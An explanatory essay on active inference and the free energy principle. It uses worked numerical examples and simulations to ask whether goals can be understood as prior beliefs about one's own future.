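# Prior beliefs as goals: does active inference explain agency, intention and salience?

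## The question and the ideas it rests on

Active inference is a theory of how brains, and perhaps other systems, perceive and act. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues developed it from the idea that a brain constantly predicts its sensory input. According to the theory, perception and action both reduce the mismatch between prediction and input. Perception does this by changing the prediction, and action does it by moving the body so that the input changes.

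Raising an arm shows what is odd about that. In the usual account of movement, the motor cortex sends commands to the muscles. Adams, Shipp and Friston (2012), in *Predictions not commands*, argued that the descending signal is instead a prediction of how the arm will feel once it is up. This feeling is proprioception, the body's sense of its own position, which comes from receptors in the muscles and joints. While the arm still hangs at the person's side, the receptors' signals differ from the prediction. In the spinal cord, this difference excites the motor neurons, and the muscle contracts. Parr, Ramstead and Friston (2025), in *Priors and proprioceptive predictions*, add that the net force falls to zero when the signals match the prediction.

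So the arm goes up because the brain predicted the sensations of a raised arm and the reflexes made the prediction true. That prediction is like a goal in that it specifies an end state, and the movement stops there. But it is also a belief about the body, and it is false until the arm is up. According to *Reflections on agranular architecture*, a paper on the motor cortex, such predictions "serve as motor intentions", but that claim needs more argument. The question is whether active inference explains what it is to have a goal or only renames goals as predictions.

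### Beliefs, surprise and free energy

A *generative model* is a probability model of how hidden states of the world produce observations. Mann, Pain and Kirchhoff (2022), in *Free energy*, build a small one out of a cat. The cat is always in the kitchen or the bedroom, and it is always either meowing or purring:

| | Meow | Purr |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 40% | 20% |
| Bedroom | 10% | 30% |

Suppose a listener in another room hears a meow. Before the sound, the table gives a 60% chance that the cat is in the kitchen. Meows make up 50% of the table, and 40 of those 50 points are in the kitchen row, so the meow raises the chance of the kitchen to 40/50, or 80%. This calculation uses Bayes' rule. The 60/40 split before the sound is the prior, and the 80/20 split after it is the posterior. A *Bayesian belief* is just a probability distribution like these, so a group of neurons or a few lines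 of code could encode one without anybody being aware of it.

The *surprise* of an observation $x$ is $-\ln p(x)$, so improbable observations have high surprise. A meow with probability 0.5 has a surprise of 0.69. An elephant in an office, the example in *Decision-Making in Repeated Games*, would have a far higher surprise. This quantity differs from the feeling of surprise. Any particular sequence of ten fair coin tosses has a surprise of 6.9, ten times that of the meow, but usually doesn't feel surprising to someone watching.

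With two rooms, the sum behind Bayes' rule is trivial. With as many hidden states as a brain has to deal with, it is usually intractable, which is why, as Doulfoukar, Pezzulo and Stuyck (2026), in *Unveiling the Aha! moment*, explain, active inference uses a substitute. The system holds an approximate belief $q(w)$ about the hidden state $w$ and adjusts it to lower the *variational free energy*:

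$$F=\sum_w q(w)\ln\frac{q(w)}{p(w,x)}=\underbrace{\sum_w q(w)\ln\frac{q(w)}{p(w)}}_{\text{straying from the prior}}+\underbrace{\sum_w q(w)\ln\frac{1}{p(x\mid w)}}_{\text{failing to explain }x}$$

Here are three beliefs the listener might adopt on hearing the meow, with their costs:

| Belief that the cat is in the kitchen | Straying from the prior | Failing to explain the meow | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
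| 60% (no change) | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 80% (Bayes' rule) | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 100% | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.92 |

A listener who doesn't revise their belief explains the meow poorly, and one who becomes certain of the cat's location ignores how much time it spends in the bedroom. The Bayesian answer has the lowest free energy, 0.69, which is exactly the surprise of the meow. Free energy can't go lower because it is an upper bound on surprise, and revising a belief can only reduce the gap between the two.

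*The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) points out that minimising free energy lowers a bound on surprise and may leave surprise itself unchanged, although people often say that it minimises surprise. However well the listener reasons, the meow remains just as improbable. To get a less surprising observation, a system has to act, changing what it observes by moving its eyes, its body or something else in the world.

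Whether a mismatch leads to revision or to action depends on *precision*, the inverse of variance, which sets how much weight a prediction or a signal carries. For example, the brain might predict an arm angle of 90 degrees while the receptors report 0. If the uncertainty about each is bell-shaped, Bayes' rule yields their average, weighted by precision. If the prediction has nine times the precision of the report, the estimate is 81 degrees. The prediction barely changes, and the muscles have to remove the mismatch. If the weights are reversed, the estimate is 9 degrees, so the brain registers that the arm is down, and the arm stays there. *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (Yon, Heyes and Press, 2020) raises the objection that, on this theory, the brain has to discount its own evidence about where the arm is in order to move it.

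Precision also sets the strength of the reflex. Parr and colleagues connect this with a familiar clinical sign, the exaggerated reflexes of patients with damage to the tract from the cortex to the spinal cord, which behave as if a damping signal were missing. The fit is only suggestive. Parr and colleagues note that a related school of motor theorists explains the stiffness that follows a stroke by a shift in the muscle length at which the reflex starts.

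### The principle and the model

Active inference rests on the *free energy principle*, the much broader claim that any system that keeps its form over time can be described as minimising the surprise of its observations. In *Am I Self-Conscious?* (2018), Friston illustrates the idea with a drop of oil in a cup of water. Someone who comes back every three minutes can still measure the oil, because it keeps returning to the same few states, whereas a drop of ink disperses and leaves nothing to measure. The states a system keeps returning to are probable for that system and therefore, by the definition of surprise, unsurprising. The same reasoning covers brains, viruses and natural selection. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022), Friston, Da Costa and colleagues accept that this makes the principle almost a tautology. They compare it to the principle of least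 action in physics, which is unfalsifiable as mathematics and gives no instructions for throwing a ball.

Active inference, in the sense that bears on agency, is a model of how a particular system works. To build one, a modeller must specify the hidden states, the observations they produce and the predictions that the system will act to fulfil. Friston and colleagues say that these choices commit the modeller to a theory that could be false. In the case of the arm, for example, Adams and colleagues reasoned that if descending signals are predictions, the fibres that carry them should resemble the feedback connections of the visual cortex, which modulate their targets, rather than the forward connections, which drive them. The free energy principle alone does not imply anything so specific. Adams and colleagues reviewed the anatomy and physiology and found the resemblance.

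Mann and colleagues give the example of a ball bearing, which rolls to the lowest point nearby and can be treated as though it were trying to minimise its gravitational energy. It does not follow that a single theory covers both the ball and an animal that seeks low ground to escape predators. Critics also dispute how general the free energy principle is, but a model of the arm could be right even if they are right about that.

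### Goals, desires and intentions

Philosophers had terms for describing goals long before anyone represented goals as probability distributions. They call behaviour *goal-directed* when it occurs because it tends to bring about some outcome. A typical case is a hungry dog that finds the gate shut and goes round by the hedge.

The best-known way of telling goals from beliefs comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957). A man goes round a shop with a list, and a detective follows him, writing down what he buys. Thompson (1998) explains in *Intention*, an encyclopedia entry on the book, that if the detective's list doesn't match the basket, he has to correct the list, whereas the shopper has to change what is in the basket. John Searle later described beliefs and desires generally in terms of this *direction of fit*. A belief has a mind-to-world direction, meaning that it ought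 to change if it doesn't match the world, while a desire has a world-to-mind direction, meaning that the world ought to change instead. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, reject this as an account of what the two states are, but it is still a good way to state the puzzle. The brain's prediction about the arm seems to describe the arm, as the detective's list describes the basket, but it functions like the shopper's list because the arm moves to match it.

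The *Humean theory of motivation* turns the contrast into a claim about what moves people to act. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, take it from Donald Davidson (1963) and Michael Smith (1987). In their version, explaining an action requires both a belief and a desire, desires do not reduce to beliefs, and only desires motivate. "Desire" here also covers approving of something or judging it a duty. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, give the example of someone who turns on the light to get to the fridge because they want to eat and believe that the fridge is in the kitchen. A Humean would say that the belief about the fridge would not move them to act without the desire to eat.

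If predictions alone can move an arm, then either the Humean theory is false or some of the states that active inference calls predictions are really desires. Smith's distinction between belief and desire makes the second option attractive. A belief that something is so tends to disappear when the person perceives that it is not so, while a desire tends to persist and disposes the person to bring the thing about. A prediction with very high precision persists in the same way. A third possibility is that a single state can be both a belief and a desire. PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation* lists, among the opponents of the Humean theory, believers in "besires", states that have both directions of fit.

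An *intention* is more than a desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Janet, who craves a yellow mango but has none left and is not willing to go shopping. She wants a mango but does not intend to get one. To carry out an intention, a person must also bring about the result in the right way. If a friend hoists someone's arm with a rope, the person's desire for the arm to be up is satisfied, and any prediction of how a raised arm feels comes true, but the person has not carried out an intention to raise it. Philosophers disagree about what exactly an intention adds to a desire.

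Daniel Dennett, beginning with the paper "Intentional Systems" (1971), explained beliefs and desires in terms of predicting a system's behaviour, whereas the discussion so far has treated them as states inside the system. One can predict a chess computer's next move from its physics, from its design, or by assuming that it wants to win, has sensible beliefs about the board and will choose a good move. This last strategy is the *intentional stance*. In Dennett's view, having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour the stance reliably predicts, and he was willing to extend it, in a very minimal form, to a thermostat.

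### What would make the account non-trivial

A thermostat is easy to describe in the language of active inference. Set to 20 degrees, it "predicts" a reading of 20, receives a reading of 17, cannot revise the prediction, and so switches on the heating. This is hardly a caricature. Baltieri and Buckley, whose work Mann and colleagues cite, recast a standard method of feedback control in engineering as a case of active inference. If the same words fit a person and a thermostat equally well, they may tell us very little about the person. An account of goals as predictions is non-trivial, in the sense that matters here, if it passes three tests:

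1. *Exclusion.* On the account, some systems have no goals.
2. *Divergence.* A system's goal can differ from what the system expects and from what it usually does.
3. *Added prediction.* Attributing the goal predicts behaviour that a simpler description of the system does not.

If a definition of having a goal excluded no systems, having a goal would mean little more than existing. If a system only had to keep to a set of characteristic states, the thermostat would have a goal, but so would the oil drop and a thermostat with its wires cut, which still hangs unchanged on the wall. It is easy to exclude some systems, however. For example, a rule that a system must act to correct an error excludes the thermostat with cut wires and keeps the working one.

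If the boiler fails in January and the room stays at 14 degrees for a month, a person living there will expect 14 but want 20. The thermostat has only one number, its setting of 20. If that number is an expectation, it is wrong all month, and if it is a goal, the thermostat has no expectation. Letting the number follow the evidence would be worse, because it would drift down to 14 and the thermostat would no longer have 20 as its goal.

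This difficulty matters for active inference because, as Mann and colleagues stress, it uses the same distribution to measure both probability and preference. They illustrate this with the temperature of a healthy cat. Several weeks of readings between 38.1 and 39.2 degrees describe both what the cat's temperature has been and where its owner would like it to stay. But the description and the preference match only because the cat was well. Readings from weeks of fever would make fever the target. Habits cause the same problem. A smoker may have the goal of quitting and still expect to smoke tomorrow, as on every other day.

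A divergence between what usually happens and the setting is not enough either. If we add a logger that records the average temperature, the thermostat contains both an average of 14 and a setting of 20. But we can still predict everything it will do from the rule "below 20, switch on".

Mann and colleagues simulated an agent at about this level. It dies if its surface temperature reaches 4 units above or below zero, and its one-line rule is to push the temperature up when it is at or below zero and down otherwise. Each push works 95% of the time. The agent's temperature stays mostly between −1 and 1, with low free energy, while a second agent that pushes at random dies after 80 steps. The one-line rule is enough to predict the surviving agent's behaviour, even though the agent also looks as though it were minimising free energy. Mann and colleagues point out that its inner state is hard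 to interpret as a belief about the outside world.

The one-line rule, "Below 20, switch on", would fail if a controller with an unreliable sensor checked a thermometer in the next room before adjusting the heating. Checking does not warm the room, and the rule does not predict it. A description would predict the check if it gave the controller a target, uncertainty about the temperature and the ability to work out which action would reduce that uncertainty. One could always add a line to the rule for this case, and another for the next, so the test is how many cases the attribution of a goal covers at once. Active inference models that compare courses of action before taking one, using a score called expected free energy, are supposed to behave like this controller.

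## How a prior belief about outcomes selects an action

The controller with the unreliable sensor has to compare actions before taking one, but the model of the arm contains only one prediction. To model choices, active inference researchers usually divide time into steps and the world into a short list of possible states. *Active Inference: A Process Theory* (Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard version. The example of an agent in a cold room with two heaters shows how it works.

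### The parts of the model

The agent cannot observe the *hidden states* directly. Here there are two of them, a warm room and a cold room. What it gets are *observations*: it feels warm or it feels cold. A *policy* is a sequence of actions, and in this example each policy is one action long. The agent can stay put, switch on a weak heater or switch on a strong one. Four arrays of probabilities complete the model:

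| Array | What it contains | In the cold room |
|---|---|---|
| **D** | Belief about the starting state | Cold, with certainty |
| **A** | Probability of each observation in each state | A warm room always feels warm, a cold room always feels cold |
| **B** | Probability of each next state, given the present state and the action | From cold to warm: 0.05 staying put, 0.8 with the weak heater, 0.99 with the strong one |
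| **C** | Prior preference over observations | Warm 0.9, cold 0.1 |

A, B and D can be used to simulate a sequence of states and observations. The simulation draws a starting state from D, draws an observation using that state's column in A, then draws the next state using the B matrix for the chosen action, and so on. Perception works backwards, from the observation to the state that probably produced it, as the listener did with the cat.

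The agent can learn A, B and D by counting what it observes. Modellers have to fix the preferences in C in advance, because these agents generally cannot learn what they should do (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025, *Prior preferences in active inference agents*). For animals, Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* that some preferences, such as the one for a body temperature around 37 degrees, are innate and so precise that experience cannot revise them. That deals with the problem of the feverish cat, since the readings would not change C. But then C does not respond to evidence, and responding to evidence is the main thing one expects of a belief.

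Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues define the *utility* of an observation as the logarithm of its preferred probability. In their simulation of a rat in a maze, finding a reward has a utility of 3, finding none has −3, and every other observation has 0. The rat "expects" a reward about 20 times as much as a neutral outcome, because $e^3$ is about 20. Only differences between utilities matter, and in the cold room the utility of warm exceeds that of cold by $\ln 9$, or about 2.2.

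### Scoring a policy

For each policy $\pi$, the agent uses B to work out which states it would probably reach, $q(s\mid\pi)$, and then A to work out what it would probably observe, $q(o\mid\pi)$. It then gives the policy a score, the *expected free energy*, and lower is better:

$$G(\pi)=\underbrace{\sum_o q(o\mid\pi)\ln\frac{q(o\mid\pi)}{C(o)}}_{\text{risk}}+\underbrace{\sum_s q(s\mid\pi)\,H[p(o\mid s)]}_{\text{ambiguity}}$$

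*Risk* measures how far the predicted observations are from the preferred ones. It is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same measure as "straying from the prior" in the variational free energy, and it is zero only if the two distributions match. *Ambiguity* is the uncertainty that would remain about the observation even if the agent knew the state. It is measured using entropy, $H$, which is the average surprise of a distribution. Da Costa and colleagues give the example of reducing ambiguity by switching on a light in the dark, which takes the agent from a state where it learns little from its observations to one where it learns a lot. If a policy has several steps, the agent adds up the scores for all of them.

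The same quantity has another form, which separates wanting to know from wanting an outcome:

$$G(\pi)=-\underbrace{\sum_o q(o\mid\pi)\sum_s q(s\mid o,\pi)\ln\frac{q(s\mid o,\pi)}{q(s\mid\pi)}}_{\text{epistemic value}}-\underbrace{\sum_o q(o\mid\pi)\ln C(o)}_{\text{expected log preference}}$$

*Epistemic value* is how far the agent expects the observation to move its belief about the state. The two forms agree if the agent's inference is exact. In that case Bayes' rule says that $q(s\mid o,\pi)/q(s\mid\pi)$ equals $p(o\mid s)/q(o\mid\pi)$. Put this ratio inside the logarithm, and epistemic value becomes the entropy of the predicted observations minus the ambiguity. Substituting that into the second form gives

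$$G(\pi)=\text{ambiguity}+\sum_o q(o\mid\pi)\ln q(o\mid\pi)-\sum_o q(o\mid\pi)\ln C(o)$$

and the last two terms together are the risk.

A brain or a computer usually has to approximate the posterior, and the forms of the expected free energy are then no longer equal. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, show that they differ by an additional divergence between the approximate posterior and the true one. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024) counts four formulations in the literature, some with preferences over observations and some over hidden states, and treats deriving them all from one definition as an unsolved problem.

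The scores then become probabilities:

$$P(\pi)=\frac{e^{-\gamma G(\pi)}}{\sum_{\pi'}e^{-\gamma G(\pi')}}$$

This function, the *softmax*, gives the most probability to the policy with the lowest score and some to the rest. The precision $\gamma$ sets how strongly it favours that policy. Full versions of the model add a term for habit and another for how well each policy explains what the agent has already observed, but neither would distinguish between the options in the cold room.

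### The choice in the cold room

For the weak heater, the risk is $0.8\ln(0.8/0.9)+0.2\ln(0.2/0.1)$, which comes to 0.044 nats, the unit of information when the logarithms are natural. Feeling warm or cold reveals the state, so the ambiguity is zero and the risk is the whole score. With $\gamma=1$:

| Policy | Chance of warm | Expected log preference | Epistemic value | $G$ (risk) | Probability |
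|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0.05 | −2.193 | 0.199 | 1.994 | 0.07 |
| Weak heater | 0.80 | −0.545 | 0.500 | 0.044 | 0.47 |
| Strong heater | 0.99 | −0.127 | 0.056 | 0.071 | 0.46 |

The agent correctly believes that the room is cold and will very probably stay cold if it does nothing, so it almost certainly turns on a heater. Like someone with a goal, it can act to change the situation without deceiving itself about what the situation is. Unlike the thermostat, which has a single number, this agent keeps its preference of 0.9 separate from its forecast of 0.05.

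The agent uses a prediction again at the last step, when it chooses an action. In the process theory, it averages its forecasts over all the policies, weighted by their probabilities, which gives an 84% chance of warmth. It then takes whichever action would bring the outcome closest to that forecast. Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues compare this to the reflex that raises the arm. The closest action is the weak heater, with a divergence of 0.004, compared with 0.315 for the strong one. Da Costa and colleagues use a simpler rule and take the most probable action, which is also the weak heater. Under either rule, the agent never chooses the strong heater in this situation, despite the 0.46 in the table.

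The weak heater is a strange choice for an agent that prefers warmth. The strong heater is more likely to warm the room, costs nothing extra, and has a much better expected log preference. The agent still favors the weak heater because risk measures the match between two distributions. A preference of 0.9 sets a target of warmth nine times out of ten, and by this measure 0.8 is closer to that target than 0.99 is. The other form of the score describes the same choice as curiosity, because the weak heater leaves more doubt about whether the room will warm up and the agent would learn more by finding out. Raising $\gamma$ makes the agent favor the weak heater more strongly. At $\gamma=16$, it chooses the weak heater with a probability of about 0.61 and the strong one with a probability of about 0.39.

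A modeller can remove the oddity by specifying a stronger preference for warmth. The ranking of the two heaters reverses when C gives warmth a probability above about 0.91, and at 0.99 the strong heater has zero risk and the agent chooses it with probability 0.60. But the number in C then represents both how much better warm is than cold and how often the agent should end up cold, and a person can like warmth nine times as much as cold without wanting to be cold one evening in ten.

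Torresan and colleagues tested how much the shape of C matters. They ran ten agents of each of four kinds for 200 episodes in a three-by-three grid, where an agent had four moves to get from one corner to the opposite one. Six of the 256 possible policies reach the goal. A *hard* goal puts nearly all the preference on one square, and a *soft* goal spreads it over the squares according to their distance from the target. Among agents that also had an intermediate goal for each step, those with hard goals all succeeded from the eighth episode onwards, while those with soft goals still failed occasionally. Among agents without intermediate goals, those with soft goals did marginally better. The agents without intermediate goals made more mistakes than those with them, but they also learned more about the grid and eventually found all six routes. So agents that share the far corner as their goal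 can still behave quite differently.

### Finding out before acting

Ambiguity was zero in the cold room example. Suppose instead that the agent has no idea whether the room is warm or cold, and it can read either a clear thermometer or a fogged one that is right 70% of the time. Reading a thermometer doesn't change the temperature, and under both policies the agent predicts "warm" and "cold" readings equally often, so the risk is 0.511 for both. The ambiguity is 0 for the clear thermometer and 0.611 for the fogged one. The agent picks the clear thermometer with a probability of about 0.65, rather than 0.5, only because it would learn more from that reading.

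Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues simulated a rat that starts in the middle of a T-shaped maze with a reward in either the left or the right arm. A cue in the lower arm shows which arm has the reward. The rat has two moves and cannot leave the left or right arm after entering it. Over 32 trials, the reward changed sides at the start and then stayed on one side. For the first 20 trials, the rat went to the cue and then to the reward. After that, it was confident enough about the reward's location to go straight there.

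The rule "visit the cue, then go where it points" predicts the rat's behaviour in the first 20 trials but fails on the rest. Expected free energy predicts its behaviour in all of them without an extra clause, because a rat that already knows where the cue points learns less from visiting it. The thermostat example could not provide an added prediction of this kind.

However, the standard model has a weakness, which is that it scores each fixed sequence of actions separately. The cue is worth visiting because the agent can react to it, but "visit the cue, then go left" is a poor plan when the reward may be on the right. In *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) built a maze with a cue, a safe option and moves that could fail at random. An agent that scored fixed sequences visited the cue in 66% of 200 episodes and reached the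 best goal in 61%. An agent whose later actions could depend on where it found itself did both in every episode.

The 2017 paper presents a *process theory* because it also proposes how neurons might carry out these calculations. Firing rates would encode the probabilities of states, the voltage across a neuron's membrane would encode their logarithms, and dopamine would encode the precision $\gamma$. The simulated neurons reproduced several patterns, including the firing of certain cells when an animal is in a particular place. Researchers already knew about these patterns, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful new prediction would be. Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues warn against taking their assignment of variables to brain areas too seriously.

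### Whether the score follows from minimising free energy

To explain goals by a single drive to minimise free energy, the theory has to explain why agents use this particular score. *Generalised free energy and active inference* (Parr and Friston, 2019) gives the usual argument, a reductio ad absurdum. It starts with a creature that minimises free energy and acts to fulfil its prior beliefs. If the creature did not believe that it would choose policies with low free energy, it would infer that it was following some other policy, and would follow it. It would then not minimise free energy, which contradicts the starting point.

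The argument assumes that the free energy of the future is a single, well-defined quantity, which Millidge and colleagues deny. They constructed what they consider the more natural extension of variational free energy to future observations and found that it does not reward exploration. Expected free energy is their quantity minus the expected information gain, so the epistemic value is, in their words, "present by construction". In the cold room, without the information gain, the weak heater scores 0.545 and the strong heater 0.127, so the agent chooses the strong one.

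Experiments support them on exploration. *Realising Synthetic Active Inference Agents, Part I* (2023) cites earlier work in which agents that chose policies by directly minimising ordinary free energy did not explore systematically. Nuijten and colleagues ran a T-maze experiment for 200 episodes. An agent whose model contained only the preference for the reward never visited the cue, and it found the reward 48% of the time, no better than guessing. To make an agent seek information by minimising ordinary free energy, they had to add what they call *epistemic priors*. One of these gives a higher prior probability to states that would produce clear observations. With the full set, the agent visited the cue and found the reward in every episode.

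So one drive is enough if the agent starts with the right priors, but these priors are unusual. *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference* (2025) points out that they are functions of the agent's own current beliefs. The listener's prior about the cat was in place before the meow, whereas an epistemic prior changes whenever the agent's beliefs change. It assigns a state higher probability because the agent would learn from it, which makes sense as an instruction to go and look but would be absurd as a belief about the world.

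### Where the preference sits

The same doubt applies to C, and the answer depends on where C goes in the model. In the 2017 version, C affects only the score that sets each policy's prior probability, not the agent's account of how the world works. The resulting belief is about the agent's own conduct, that it will probably switch on a heater. Its forecast for staying put remains at 5%. Da Costa and colleagues accordingly describe a preference as "something an agent (believes it) is likely to work towards", which doesn't require the agent to believe it will succeed.

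Parr and Friston compared this with a second version, in which C belongs to the generative model itself. They treat future observations as hidden states, which only the passage of time will reveal, and C becomes a prior belief about them. A single quantity, the *generalised free energy*, then covers both perception and choice, and the reductio becomes unnecessary. For a future step, the score is

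$$\mathcal{G}(\pi)=\underbrace{\sum_s q(s\mid\pi)\ln\frac{q(s\mid\pi)}{p(s\mid\pi)}}_{\text{complexity}}+\text{risk}+\text{ambiguity}$$

where $p(s\mid\pi)$ is what B predicts. The new term, *complexity*, is there because the agent's belief $q$ no longer has to equal that prediction. The agent adjusts $q$ until the total is as low as possible, and this pulls its beliefs about the future towards what it prefers. Parr and Friston call the result an optimistic distortion.

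In the cold room, their update rule makes $q$ proportional to the square root of B's prediction times C:

| Policy | Chance of warm according to B | Chance of warm the agent believes | $\mathcal{G}$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0.05 | 0.41 | 1.306 | 0.12 |
| Weak heater | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.020 | 0.44 |
| Strong heater | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.050 | 0.43 |

The agent now believes that if it sits still in a cold room, there is a 41% chance that the room will warm up by itself. This belief lowers the risk of sitting still from 1.99 to 0.73, but the complexity term adds 0.58. The total of 1.31 is still much higher than for either heater, so the agent gets up. The predicted probability of warmth with the strong heater falls slightly, because the probability of warmth under C is only 0.9.

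The choice probabilities barely differ from those in the first version, so it would be hard to tell the two agents apart by watching them. Parr and Friston found the same in their T-maze, where both agents went to the cue and then to the reward, and differed only in their beliefs. At the start, the agent with C in its policy prior expected to go to the cue and stay there, while the agent with C in its model expected to end up in one of the arms that might hold the reward.

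If C is in the generative model, the claim that goals are beliefs is close to literally true, because the agent believes that it will probably get what it prefers and acts in line with that. Parr and Friston defend the idea by arguing that nobody would shop for dinner ingredients without believing that they would end up eating. But a cook who thinks the oven will probably break down can still go shopping if that improves the chances of dinner. Likewise, in Parr and Friston's own simulation, the agent that expected to stay at the cue still went on to the reward, so expecting to reach a goal isn't necessary for pursuing it.

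Optimism can also harm planning. A planner that reasons backwards from the assumption that it has succeeded tends to assume that chance events went its way, a problem Nuijten and colleagues call optimistic inference. They tested an agent in a grid where it had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal while seeing only the squares around it. With the preference inside its model and no correction, the agent succeeded in 4% of 100 episodes, even though it was also penalized for departing from its model's predictions. Correcting for the agent's inability to control chance raised this to 89%.

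Kenny (2025), in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, also treats future observations as hidden variables and does without expected free energy, using a single divergence for perception and action. Millidge and colleagues instead use two models. One predicts what will happen as accurately as it can. The other is a copy biased towards what the agent wants, and the agent acts to make the two match. Millidge and colleagues argue that this removes a puzzle about how an agent with only a biased model could make accurate predictions. It also makes the goal easy to locate, because the goal is the bias in the copy. Without that bias, the agent would still predict the consequences of every action as before, but it would no longer prefer any of them.

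## The view that goals are beliefs about one's own future

The strongest version of active inference treats wanting as a form of believing, rather than giving the agent a second, biased model for what it wants. A goal is an outcome that the agent expects, before considering any evidence, to bring about, so the agent needs no separate desire, reward signal or cost function. In *Hierarchical Active Inference*, a paper on motivation, prior beliefs replace incentive value. These priors are "subpersonal", meaning that they are part of how the brain works and need not be opinions the person holds.

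In *Bayesian inferences about the self (and others)*, Moutoussis, Fearon and colleagues (2014) describe someone going to the pub who, given a choice between hot chocolate and Guinness, would choose hot chocolate three times out of four. This person's goals are then 0.75 for hot chocolate and 0.25 for Guinness. The paper describes goals as outcomes that "we realistically expect (hope) that we can reach". But someone who learns that the pub has run out of chocolate may still hope for it without expecting it, and defenders of the thesis have to explain that difference using predictions alone.

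### A car that expects to reach the top

In *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009) tried to show that an agent can do without reward. They did this by solving a standard problem in control theory, in which a car in a valley has to park at the top of a hill. Its engine is too weak to drive straight up, so it has to reverse up the opposite slope first and use the momentum. The usual methods rely on a *value function*, which scores each combination of position and speed by the reward the car can expect from there on.

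Friston and colleagues did it in three stages. First they added forces to the simulated landscape until a car in it would roll to the parking place without using its engine. Then they ran 16 trials with the engine off, giving the agent a random push each time and letting it learn how things move in this landscape. Finally they removed the extra forces, stopped the learning and turned the engine on. The agent still expected to go backwards up one slope and then swing up the other. The engine corrected any departure from that expected motion, and the car parked. A strong simulated wind had little effect, because the agent did not expect wind and the engine cancelled it out.

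The agent needed no value function while it was driving, but the researchers had already built the target into the landscape used to train it. Friston and colleagues anticipate the complaint that they did the hard work themselves, and they reply that "it is us that have desired states in mind, not the agent." They offer this as a defence, since it leaves the agent with nothing to do but learn to perceive. Taken literally, though, it means that the goal belongs to the researchers and not to the car. They also stopped the learning. An agent that went on learning might have discovered that cars in this valley roll to the bottom, and the simulation does not show whether it would still have expected to park.

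In another simulation in the same paper, the agent expects to move along a Lorenz attractor, a looping path that never exactly repeats, in an environment where everything would otherwise come to rest. Because it holds this expectation with very high precision, it pushes itself around the loops indefinitely. This motion serves no desirable goal, but the mechanism will make the agent follow any path it expects firmly enough.

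### Believing that one will choose well

The claim that active inference does without cost functions is stronger in some papers than in others. In *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors*, by Friston and Ping Ao, the agent solves the mountain-car problem almost immediately without learning a value function, but the modellers give it a cost function. In other work from 2012, Friston and two colleagues put the costs into prior beliefs about how one state follows another and which state comes last. They also added the agent's own control to the hidden states it infers. The 2009 car's model did not represent action, so the car could not have beliefs about what it was going to do.

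Friston, Schwartenbeck and colleagues (2013), in *The anatomy of choice*, built on this. Their agent starts with a belief about its own conduct, namely that it will choose whatever brings the outcomes it can reach closest to the outcomes it desires:

$$\ln P(\pi\mid s_t)=-\gamma\sum_{s_T}p(s_T\mid s_t,\pi)\ln\frac{p(s_T\mid s_t,\pi)}{C(s_T)}+\text{constant}$$

Here $s_t$ is the present state, $s_T$ is the final one, and $C$ gives the desired probability of each final state. The sum is the risk term of expected free energy, applied only to the end of the game, and there is no ambiguity term. The agent works out what it will probably do and then draws its action from that belief.

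Friston and colleagues applied this view to a waiting game of 16 rounds. The agent begins with a low offer, which it can accept at any time. While it waits, a high offer may replace the low one, or the low one may disappear, and its disappearance becomes more likely as the game goes on. The utilities they chose amount to a prior belief of 0.78 that the agent will end up having accepted the high offer. Yet even if the low offer never disappeared, a high one would turn up only half the time. The goal therefore doesn't match anything the agent can forecast, but it still guides the agent's choice.

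In one run, the high offer came in the eleventh round and the agent took it. Until then, the agent kept believing that it would accept the low offer three or four rounds later. It waited because it always thought it was more likely to accept later than now. In another run, the offer disappeared after the fourth round. The agent knew that accepting was now futile, but it grew more and more inclined to accept because every policy on its list included an acceptance at some point. This is awkward for the thesis because the agent had a prior belief about its own future conduct that served no goal.

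Several familiar features of choice follow from the model. The divergence splits into two terms, so a policy's value is its expected utility plus the entropy of the final states it might lead to. Friston and colleagues call the entropy an exploration bonus, though it rewards keeping options open whether or not the agent learns anything. In the waiting game, the entropy term delays acceptance slightly, most noticeably when the two offers are worth the same. It also made the agent in the cold room prefer the weak heater. If the model is right, people should spread their choices over equally good outcomes as widely as they can. An experimenter could test this by varying entropy and utility separately.

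The model also produces the softmax rule, which economists and psychologists already used to describe people who usually, but not always, take the better option. The modellers built this rule in by giving the prior belief about policies a softmax form, although Friston and colleagues find it remarkable that the rule follows from variational principles. The real change is that the agent infers $\gamma$, as a measure of its confidence that it can reach its goals, whereas economists usually fit this number to people's behaviour.

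A less expected result is that the agent is optimistic about its present state, because its belief about that state depends partly on how well it could do from each possible state. Suppose the evidence leaves two states equally likely, one has a value 0.5 higher than the other, and the precision $\gamma$ is 4. The update then multiplies the odds of the better state by $e^{4\times0.5}$, or about 7.4, and the agent becomes 88% confident that it is in that state. Lower precision would reduce the bias, but at zero precision every policy would look the same to the agent, so it could no longer choose.

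### Desires as predictions that persist

The philosopher Andy Clark argues in *Beyond desire?* (2019) that desires are webs of prior beliefs which shape the brain's predictions, and that a single kind of state fills the roles of both belief and desire. On this view, these states differ only in timescale and precision. Someone who wants to learn the cello might expect for years that they will one day play it. This evening they expect to practise, and once they have picked up the bow, their brain predicts the feel of the next stroke. The long-standing expectations are background priors, while the momentary ones are active predictions that move the arm if they are precise enough.

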